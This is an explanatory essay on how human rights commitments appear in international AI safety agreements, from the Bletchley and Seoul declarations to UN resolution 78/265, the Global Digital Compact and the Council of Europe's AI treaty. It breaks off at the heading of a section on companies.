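# Human rights in international AI safety agreements: how the commitment is put into practice

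## Human rights law and AI safety agreements in outline

Human rights are entitlements that states owe to people under international law. AI safety agreements are declarations, company pledges and treaties in which governments or developers commit to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The best-known series began in November 2023 with a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and several agreements promise to protect human rights. That promise joins two fields with separate histories. Human rights law took shape after the Second World War and works through duties, courts and individual complaints. AI safety is much younger and relies mainly on measuring what AI models can do.

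### Where human rights come from, and what states owe

The modern law starts with the UN General Assembly's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). A declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, and this one was seen at the time as a first step towards a bill of rights with legal as well as moral force, according to the United Nations booklet *The International Bill of Human Rights* (1978). The bill gained legal force in 1976, when two treaties that the General Assembly had adopted together in December 1966 took effect. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) covers rights such as life, privacy, free expression and a fair trial. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* covers rights such as work, health and education.

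The European Convention on Human Rights, the American Convention and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also protect rights at the regional level. Some regions have commissions or courts that hear complaints from individuals. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains that a person must normally try the national courts first.

Under these treaties, states have duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) gives the usual definitions. A state respects a right by not interfering with it, protects it by guarding people against abuse by others, including businesses, and fulfils it by taking positive steps so that people can enjoy it. For example, a state respects the privacy of mail when the police do not interfere with the post, protects it when the law stops a courier firm from opening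 parcels without good reason, and fulfils it when the government sets up an office where people can complain.

For AI, the duty to protect matters most, because private companies build most of the advanced models. John Ruggie, then the UN's special representative on business and human rights, called this duty a "standard of conduct" in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). A state is responsible for failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies, but not for every abuse itself. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes the same position in *General Comment No. 31* (2004). So if an AI product harms someone's rights and the government investigates properly, the government may have met its treaty obligations even though the harm happened.

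### Absolute and qualified rights

Some rights are absolute, which means they allow no exceptions. Article 7 of the Covenant, for example, bans torture, which no emergency or competing interest can justify. A state may restrict most other rights, known as qualified rights, if it can show good enough reasons.

People often confuse this rule with a separate one about emergencies. When a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations, and lists the articles it may never suspend. The list covers both the ban on torture and freedom of religion. Some of the listed rights can still be restricted in ordinary times. A state may limit religious practice to protect public safety, for example.

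Privacy is a qualified right, but Article 17 does not list the purposes for which a state may restrict it, as the articles on movement and expression do. It forbids only interference that is "arbitrary or unlawful". The Committee interprets bans on arbitrary measures as requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality, according to *Reporting under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2021), a manual from OHCHR, the UN human rights office.

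The limitation test has four parts. Suppose a woman comes home from a region with an outbreak of a deadly infection, and the health office orders her to stay indoors for ten days. The order restricts her freedom of movement.

- **Basis in law.** A law already in force must give the health office this power. An official's say-so is not enough.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve a purpose that the treaty allows. Article 12, on movement, names public health as one.
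- **Necessity.** The state must have no way to achieve the aim without restricting the right. If a quick, reliable test could show that she is not infected, the order fails here.
- **Proportionality.** The order must be no broader than the danger calls for, and must be the least intrusive measure that would work. Ten days might match the incubation period of the disease. Three months would not.

The state bears the burden of proof, so the health office has to show that the order meets all four conditions. Even then, the restriction may not destroy the essence of the right. Governments often invoke national security for new technologies, but OHCHR reads this aim narrowly. It covers serious threats, such as force against the nation's existence or territory, and cannot be used as a pretext for vague limits.

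### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

States, not AI developers, are the parties to these treaties, which generally place no direct legal duties on businesses. National law mostly determines what a company owes to the people it harms.

A UN expert body tried to change this by drafting norms that would have imposed on companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states have accepted. Business groups and human rights advocates fought over the draft, and few governments supported it. The UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it and in 2005 asked for a special representative instead, a post that went to Ruggie. He produced the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Governments could agree to them largely because they create no new legal obligations.

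Under the United Nations principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, while companies have a "responsibility to respect" them, meaning that they should not infringe people's rights and should deal with the harm when they do. The principles call for a company to have a public policy commitment approved at its most senior level, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to provide remedy.

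In due diligence, the most detailed part, the company assesses its actual and possible effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and tells outsiders about it. It should start early and repeat the exercise before major decisions, such as a product launch. The assessment has to deal with "specific impacts on specific people", and the company should consult those people directly where it can. The assessment covers risks to them rather than to the company's reputation or share price, although the two often occur together.

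How much the company must then do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to remedy it. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business partner, it should use whatever influence it has over the partner, but the principles do not require it to provide a remedy itself. A developer that sells access to a model therefore has an interest in which description applies when a customer misuses it.

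### The kinds of AI safety agreement

Most AI safety agreements are declarations by states. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union set out shared concerns and resolved to cooperate. Such a declaration is a political statement that nobody can enforce in court.

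Its main subject was frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. A model can therefore leave the frontier when better ones appear. The signatories gave developers of frontier models a particularly strong responsibility for safety and named evaluations as one way to meet it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might check whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to break into a computer network.

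Governments wanted to be able to run such tests themselves. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched a public body to test models and research their risks, which ministers described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI Safety Institute. Other countries followed. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed creating more institutes and linking them. Some institutes have since changed their names.

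Company pledges are the second main type. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

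Treaties are the rarest type of international AI safety agreement. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has drawn up an AI treaty, which binds the states that ratify it.

### Thresholds and rights

A risk threshold is the level of exposure to a danger that a society or person is willing to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the idea to Cold War risk analyses of nuclear systems, and objects that there is no internationally agreed level for AI, so industry labs and AI safety organisations have been setting it themselves. AI thresholds are also vaguer than nuclear ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits. An AI developer usually describes a capability or scenario that would be too dangerous, whereas a nuclear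 regulator might cap the yearly probability of an accident.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how one developer sets its thresholds. The company starts from catastrophic outcomes, works back through the events that could lead to them, and bases each threshold on how far a model would uniquely enable someone to bring about those events. The outcomes must be plausible, devastating on a large scale, and either immediate or beyond repair.

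*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) gives the example of AI translation errors that led to the rejection of refugees' asylum applications. Such errors fall below a threshold for catastrophic harm, and by that measure a new version of the model that made half as many would look like an improvement. Human rights law starts from the individual applicant. She has a right to seek asylum, and she may also have a discrimination claim if the errors fall mostly on speakers of certain languages. Even if the system translated the other 99 files correctly, somebody has to decide whether she was wronged and, if her rights were restricted, what justified the restriction.

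*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes this point about race, arguing that the rules for when a company must act leave out harms to particular groups, such as Black people, because those rules cover only catastrophe. This accurately describes frameworks like the one above. A company may well test for bias under another policy, but a bad result there will not trigger its promise to stop.

Human rights law works best after harm has occurred and when the victim can be named, so a court judgment is not much use against an engineered pandemic. The threshold approach has an advantage here because it aims to stop a model before anyone gets hurt. Rights law narrows this gap because the duty to protect includes prevention. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the right to life as the starting point for an international obligation on states to regulate AI that could threaten human existence. The UN guidance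 for companies also refers to risk, but it treats severity as the predominant factor and gives probability a lesser role, mainly in deciding what to deal with first. The safety and rights approaches therefore largely agree about mass death but differ over serious harm to a few people.

The EU has tried to combine the two approaches in a single law. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, the EU's term for the rights in its own Charter. It is disputed whether anyone can calculate risk this way. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the combination makes sense if the Act is read as a balancing exercise that weighs the harm to rights against the purpose of the system, and then the benefit of regulation against its burdens. For example, the Act bans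 emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

By contrast, Leufer argues in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that moving away from the rights-based approach of EU data protection law undermines the protection of human rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) traces the disagreement to the question of how much discrimination is acceptable. Science can show what causes an AI system to discriminate, but the acceptable level is a political choice. Under a human rights approach, any impact that remains after safeguards calls for further remedy.

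That last demand goes too far if taken strictly, because the limitation test in rights law also lets states interfere with qualified rights to some extent. Rights law and thresholds differ in who must justify the interference, and to whom. A state that restricts a right must give reasons that a court can check, and it must be able to give them to the person affected. A company that applies a threshold does the calculation itself, usually in private and with an interest in the result. Gasiola and colleagues, who support measurement, see the same danger, which they call "risk hacking". If providers choose the method, they can choose one that puts their product in a lower category.

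### From a text to a remedy

Putting a promise to protect human rights into practice takes several steps. The parties first write it into an agreement, and it matters whether they put it in the operative part, which sets out what they will do, or among the things they merely welcome or recognise. Someone then has to decide which rights it covers. Next, someone must test the model or assess how a particular system affects the people around it. Someone with authority must use the findings to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw the system. When these steps fail to prevent harm, the person harmed needs a remedy, such as a correction, compensation or an order to stop.

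The asylum seeker with the faulty translation depends on each of these steps. If the list of rights leaves out asylum, no one will look for her problem. If the developer tests only widely spoken languages, the test will miss it. If the test finds it but the testers cannot block the product's release, the finding will not help her. By then her application has failed, and she needs an official or a judge with the power to reopen it.

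## What the international declarations say about human rights

The first of these steps is the wording, and the meaning of a diplomatic text depends mostly on its verbs. Governments that "note" or "welcome" something have promised nothing, while those that "resolve" or "commit" to do something can at least be questioned later about whether they did it. No court can enforce the summit declarations and UN texts below, so such questioning is almost the only pressure available.

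A UN resolution is fairly easy to read this way because it has a fixed layout. The General Assembly first states what it recalls and recognises, then sets out in numbered paragraphs what it decides, calls for or encourages. Summit declarations mix the two, so the reader has to check each sentence for which verb governs the words "human rights", who has to act, and by when.

### Four summits

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, published by the UK government, mentions human rights in each of its first three paragraphs and nowhere else. In the first, the signatories welcome the international community's efforts so far to protect human rights. In the second, they say AI could help people to enjoy these rights, for example through better health services and education. In the third, they accept that AI poses significant risks in areas of daily life such as housing, employment and justice.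 They welcome "the recognition that the protection of human rights", along with fairness, privacy and several other things, "needs to be addressed". They add, more firmly, that addressing all of this is necessary and urgent, but they don't say who should do it or by when.

The declaration then turns to frontier AI. The signatories "resolve" to work together for AI that is human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a research network on frontier safety, and to keep an international dialogue going. Their agenda for frontier risk has two items, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them, including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. These paragraphs do not mention human rights. The closest references are arguably the term "human-centric" and a phrase in the agenda about AI's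 impact on societies. The paragraphs name cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control, but contain no instruction to test whether a model discriminates.

Six months later, in the Seoul Declaration, leaders called for more international cooperation, partly "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". This goes further than Bletchley by making the protection of rights a purpose of the cooperation. The leaders did not say what the cooperation would involve, although they were more specific about AI safety institutes one paragraph earlier. In the UK government's published text, they also noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and welcomed a UN resolution from two months before, whose language on rights goes well beyond their own.

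The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It mentions human rights twice. One mention is in paragraph 1.3, which deals with models that could help non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons. There the ministers affirm that it remains important to act consistently with international law, such as the chemical and biological weapons conventions, a Security Council resolution and international human rights law. They do not explain what human rights law adds. They may have had in mind the right to life of the people such a weapon would kill, or they may have wanted to remind governments to respect privacy and the right to a fair trial when pursuing people who seek these weapons. Either way, the phrase "in accordance with each state's obligations"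 means that no state took on new obligations.

The other mention is in paragraph 3.1, where the ministers recognise AI's potential for "protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms", along with its potential for strengthening social safety nets and guarding against disasters. That paragraph does not mention that AI might also threaten rights.

The most useful passage for human rights is paragraph 1.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although it does not mention them. It encourages developers and deployers to promote accountability by seeking to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". This is close to the due diligence process in the UN Guiding Principles, and it includes remedy, which neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul leaders' text mentions. But the statement does not specify what kind of impact it means, so a company could do everything it asks by fixing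 security flaws, without considering effects on people such as asylum applicants.

The same statement has a much more definite plan for severe risks. The ministers intended to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The statement names no comparable task, partners or deadline for human rights.

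France widened the AI Action Summit, held in February 2025, to 100 countries, added four days of scientific and cultural activities, and hung banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. In the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants want AI to be "human rights based" and see a need for a global reflection that takes in human rights law along with safety, innovation, consumer protection and other subjects. Calling for a reflection commits them to little. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, calls the statement's language on rights "weak and generic". That criticism is fair, although the language in the Bletchley declaration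 was no stronger.

Fifty-seven states and bodies such as the UN and the OECD signed the declaration in Paris, according to the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. The United States and Britain did not, and none of the reasons reported here concerns human rights. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* links the American refusal to Vice-President Vance's criticism of excessive regulation that week, and reports that a British spokesperson said the initiative was not in the country's interest. The Taipei Times (2025) gives another British explanation, that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance".

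The words "human rights" no longer appear a year later, in the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration does not contain "safety" either. The organisers list 92 endorsers, which are the EU, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and 90 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States. The endorsers give no reason for the omission.

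The declaration instead deals mostly with access: affordable computing, skills, energy efficiency and AI for science. Some of this overlaps with economic and social rights. For instance, the endorsers want AI to help people reach knowledge, services and opportunities, which is close to what the rights to education and work are about. But wider access to education is a policy goal that a government can drop, whereas people can hold a government to a right to education. The endorsers mostly "take note of" a series of charters, platforms and playbooks, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The only things they promise to respect, in two places, are "national sovereignty" and "national laws".

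The New Delhi declaration omits human rights, but this does not change states' existing duties. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is still bound by it. However, campaigners who want to hold a government to its summit promises cannot quote a sentence on human rights from this declaration, which is the most recent and has the most endorsers.

### The UN texts

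The resolution that the leaders welcomed in Seoul is UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led the drafting. More than 120 other member states backed the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Mishra's (2024) report for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

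Paragraph 5 contains the strongest statement on human rights in any of these texts. The Assembly calls on all states, and "where applicable" on others, not to use any AI system that is "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law, and to stop if they already do. The same call covers systems that create "undue risks" for people's rights, above all where those people are vulnerable. This resembles a company's promise to stop at a risk threshold, but here the threshold is a breach of rights or the risk of one, and nobody needs to show a catastrophe.

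The word "impossible" in paragraph 5 sets a high bar, because a government can operate almost any system lawfully somewhere, under some conditions. In the example of the asylum applicant with the mistranslated file, the asylum office could have had an interpreter check the software's output. Lawful operation was therefore possible, and she would have to argue that the risk was "undue", a term the Assembly did not define or appoint anyone to judge. The paragraph also covers only the use of a system, although the Assembly's description of an AI life cycle includes development, sale and procurement. It arguably does not cover a company that builds such a system and sells it abroad.

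Paragraph 6 offers more to people affected by automated decisions. The Assembly encourages states to promote notice and explanation for them, along with human review or "effective redress". It also encourages testing standards that protect people from discrimination, and investment in impact assessments that protect human rights. In paragraph 9, it encourages companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles. These paragraphs outline most of the practical measures that the summits left out. But the Assembly only encourages these measures, and it qualifies paragraph 6 with "where appropriate" and a reference to each state's national priorities.

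States used stronger verbs six months later in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider pact. They wrote, "We commit to respect, protect and promote human rights in the digital space," and said they would uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of new technologies. They agreed to make their digital legislation comply with that law and to set up safeguards, including human rights due diligence, oversight and remedy mechanisms. They also called on technology companies to carry out due diligence and impact assessments and to provide access to remedy.

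The Compact's wording is close to that of the treaties, which require states to respect, protect and *fulfil* rights, but it replaces "fulfil", the most demanding of the three duties, with "promote". Many of the Compact's commitments, from internet access to data standards, have a deadline of 2030, but those on human rights have no deadline. The German Friedrich Naumann Foundation notes that successive drafts of the Compact grew vaguer as negotiators looked for wording that everyone could accept.

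The Compact's chapter on AI promises an approach "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law". It set up two institutions, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) fixed the details. The panel has 40 members and writes a yearly report. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year to discuss seven subjects, of which human rights is the fifth, with a view to sustainable development and closing digital divides. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, as do resolution 78/265, the Compact and the Paris statement.

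The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by naming human rights as one of his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. One of the four thematic sessions covered human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

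Many delegations did not raise human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, examined the written statements. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* concludes that the need for a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions". That may be right, but an omission from one short statement is weak evidence for it. Japan and Türkiye were both among the original sponsors of resolution 78/265, which calls for an end to the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

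The Dialogue's output was a summary by its two co-chairs. It carries less political weight because states did not negotiate it, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence. The third was that respect for human rights, and above all the safety of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than the General Assembly's wording two years earlier, in 2024, that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout that life cycle.

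### The texts side by side

| Text | Where human rights appear | Main verbs | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | First three paragraphs; absent from the frontier agenda | "welcome", "needs to be addressed" | None |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Preamble; operative paragraphs 5, 6 and 9 | "calls upon", "encourages" | Stop using systems that cannot comply; assess impacts; offer redress |
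| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Paragraph 5 | "call for" cooperation "to protect and promote" | Cooperation, with no content given |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 1.3 (weapons) and 3.1 (benefits) | "affirm", "recognize" | None for rights by name; 1.1 encourages remedy of "adverse impacts" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Principles; objectives 3, 4 and 5 | "commit", "will uphold" | Compliant laws, due diligence, oversight and remedy, with no deadline |
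| Paris statement, February 2025 | Description of the summit's approach; subjects for global reflection | Stresses a need | Reflection |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Nowhere | None | None |
| Co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | Third of four areas of convergence | "must be considered" | None specified |

The texts that deal least with frontier models have the strongest language on human rights. In resolution 78/265 and the Compact, states used the terms of human rights law, but they wrote about AI or digital technology in general and set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments discussed thresholds and model testing but said little about human rights.

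### Whether safety agreements should cover rights

Not everyone thinks this is a fault. The case for putting human rights into safety agreements goes roughly like this:

1. A safety agreement should protect people from serious harm by AI.
2. AI already does serious harm to some people, for example through discrimination or wrong official decisions.
3. Human rights law is the standard that states have already accepted for judging such harm.
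4. So a safety agreement that leaves human rights out is incomplete.

The second premise is hard to dispute, and the Bletchley signatories accepted most of it when they listed the risks AI poses in daily life. Campaigners complain that governments then failed to act on it. An article in the Indian outlet The Wire argues that doomsday narratives, mostly from industry, dominated the British and South Korean summits and that national "AI sovereignty" dominated the Paris one, leaving no room to discuss harms to human rights. ARTICLE 19 wants AI safety itself to be "grounded in human rights". It also argues that this would increase public trust in developers and reduce their legal costs, which is plausible, but it offers no figures.

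The third premise is a little weaker, because states have ratified different treaties, and those treaties generally do not bind the companies that build the models. Still, it is hard to think of another standard for harm to individuals that is nearly as widely accepted.

Opponents mostly dispute the first premise. They argue that "safety" in these agreements means only extreme risks from the most capable models, and that other bodies already handle the rest. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* takes this view of Bletchley, whose focus on extreme risks "complemented" work on a much wider set of issues at the UN, the OECD and the G20. One can hold this position and still care a great deal about discrimination, because human rights have their own courts, committees and council, while models that could help cause a pandemic had no international forum until Bletchley.

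A division of labour only works if each side can do its share. A human rights court cannot examine a model before release, but a safety institute may be able to. If the institute tests only for weapons and loss of control, the court will get the discrimination case years later with little evidence of how the model behaved. Human rights officials seem to have noticed this. In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called for independent verification and common safety limits on AI, which people who work on AI safety usually ask for, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Opponents can answer that an engineer who tests whether models help with pathogens has no training in necessity and proportionality, and may end up labelling a bias score "human rights". That danger is real, but it is a better reason to hire human rights lawyers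 for the tests than to leave rights out of the agreement.

The other argument against including human rights is that fewer countries would sign. Addressing catastrophic risks requires cooperation from the countries with the most advanced AI, including China and the United States. Some governments will stay away if a summit scrutinizes their human rights records, so the argument is that the text should cover only the risks that concern everyone.

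At the Bletchley summit, Computer Weekly asked Bruno Le Maire, then the French finance minister, how seriously to take the declaration's human rights commitments, given the poor records of some signatories. He replied that the summit was "not the right place to dispute about human rights" in particular countries. The article's headline, *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*, is broader than his remark. He declined to discuss countries' records, but he did not object to human rights in the declaration, which his government had just signed. When another reporter asked about working with China, he said, "It depends if you want to be efficient or not."

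His position is coherent, because governments at a summit can write human rights into a text and leave the UN Human Rights Council to examine each country. But someone still has to ask Computer Weekly's question eventually, and the Bletchley signatories did not arrange for that.

The Paris statement is the usual example of a text that became too broad. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, argues that it took up the wrong issues, neglected misuse and loss of control, and "fractured the international community". Besides Britain and the United States, he names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines as Bletchley signatories that had not signed in Paris. This is some evidence against broad texts in general but very little against including human rights, since all six countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which both mention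 human rights. Four of them (Britain, Israel, Türkiye and the United States) were also among the original sponsors of resolution 78/265.

The record shows that naming human rights does not drive states away, since Resolution 78/265 refers to them throughout and had more than 120 backers. Opponents of including them can fairly reply that the resolution is full of qualifications, and that adoption without a vote lets a government keep quiet about a paragraph it dislikes. They can also point to New Delhi, where 90 countries endorsed a text that leaves out human rights, but those countries promised almost nothing, which would make a text on any subject easy to sign. Whether a firm human rights duty would drive states away is unknown, because no summit has tried to combine one with commitments on frontier models.

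Some opponents of including human rights worry more about summit time than about signatures. Wildeford warns that there may not be many more summits before the extreme risks become much more realistic, and that time spent on other subjects is lost. The New Delhi text fits this argument poorly, because it dropped human rights and gave the space to access and development rather than frontier safety. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to the technology as the only recurring theme at the Geneva Dialogue that could produce commitments.

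Some of the civil society groups in Geneva no longer treat human rights and extreme risks as competing priorities. Their report, CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, puts biometric mass surveillance and social scoring on the same list of proposed prohibitions as AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence include no prohibitions of either kind. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. This time the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, so governments will have to negotiate the wording on human rights themselves.

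## The Council of Europe treaty and the duties it creates

The main treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unlike a summit declaration, it binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. According to the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, joined the negotiations.

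The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The drafters name the Bletchley Declaration as one of their inspirations, but they wrote no specific rules for frontier models. The treaty's duties do not yet bind anyone, because it needs five ratifications to enter into force and has one, from the EU.

### Existing rights, applied to AI

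Article 1 sets the aim that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The lifecycle runs from design to retirement and includes data collection, testing and supply.

Article 4 of the treaty requires each party to have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law. The treaty creates no new human rights. The explanatory report lists 25 instruments that the negotiating states may have joined. Few of these states have joined all 25, so Article 4 will require different things of different parties.

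Article 5, on democracy, requires parties to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts, and that seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. "Seek to ensure" is a weaker duty than the "ensure" of Article 4, because a state can meet it even if its measures fail.

The principles in Chapter III vary in the same way:

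| Article | Principle | What each party has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Have measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure requirements suited to the context and risks, including for identifying AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
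| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Have measures to ensure respect for equality, and others aimed at overcoming inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | Ensure protection of both, with effective safeguards |
| 12 | Reliability | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote it |
| 13 | Safe innovation | "Called upon" to enable supervised test environments, as appropriate |

Article 10 is probably the most demanding. The drafters explain that a party must not only forbid less favourable treatment but also have measures against structural and historical inequalities. Article 12 covers the subjects closest to AI safety, such as robustness and cybersecurity, but has some of the weakest wording in the chapter.

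Most of these duties begin with the words "adopt or maintain", so a government that thinks its present laws are good enough need not pass new ones. The drafters also accept guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures where a party considers them appropriate. They reason that human rights law imposes an obligation of result, so a state may choose its means as long as the outcome conforms to its obligations. Human rights treaties do work this way, but it's hard to show that a state has failed to reach a result as general as respect for "individual autonomy".

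### The duty to assess and reduce risks

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose, by considering their actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how people will use the system and how severe and probable the impacts are. They must apply repeatedly throughout the system's lifecycle and include monitoring and written records. "Where appropriate", they must also take into account the views of the people whose rights are at stake, and require testing before first use and after significant changes.

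Much of Article 16 resembles due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles, although it does not rank severity above probability as the UN guidance does. The drafters also allow an assessment to consider projected benefits for society as a whole. This makes it closer to cost-benefit analysis than to the limitation test, in which a benefit to other people does not by itself justify restricting someone's right. Article 21 provides some protection because it says that nothing in the treaty may limit the rights people already have.

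The duty falls on states, which have wide discretion in how they pass it on. According to the explanatory report, a party may sort AI systems into risk categories by law, have the organisations responsible for the systems assess them, or do both. It may also require assessments only for certain categories. No particular method of assessing impacts is compulsory, not even HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's own.

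Article 16 also requires a party that considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. The drafters advise considering a ban only when the risk is unacceptable and after looking for ways to reduce it. They say any ban should come with a review procedure so that the government can lift it later.

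If a party to the treaty concludes that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, it only has to assess whether to ban that use. Article 4 should prevent the government from simply continuing the use, but the government still decides whether to ban it. UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 is stricter because it calls for an end to the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it isn't binding. The treaty's duty to assess a ban applies to uses of AI and not capabilities, so it doesn't work like a severe-risk threshold. For instance, a party could ban police from using a model for mass surveillance while the developer continued to make the model more powerful.

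### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three exemptions, and they differ in strength.

The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They add that other international law still covers military AI.

A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an intelligence agency or a contractor carries them out. The exemption comes with the understanding that these activities comply with human rights law. According to the explanatory report, a security measure that interferes with rights must still pass the limitation test, as far as the state's human rights treaties require it. But the AI treaty's own duties, such as risk assessment and independent oversight, do not apply.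 The treaty still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake. If a system has both national security and other uses, the treaty covers the other uses.

In practice, much will depend on who decides what counts as national security. The treaty does not define the term, and a government that buys one face-recognition system for both its border police and its intelligence service has an incentive to define it broadly.

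The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a company develops a model that ranks job applicants. The treaty doesn't apply if the company tests the model on invented CVs, but it does apply if the company tests it on real applicants and employers reject some of them as a result.

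This exemption is limited, because once the system becomes available, its design and development must in principle comply with the treaty too. A developer cannot excuse biased training data on the grounds that it was collected during research. But this duty does not cover a dangerous model that stays inside the company. The treaty also does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that only the developer's own staff use. Article 25 partly fills the gap by requiring parties to exchange information, as appropriate, on risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector.

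### What each party decides about companies

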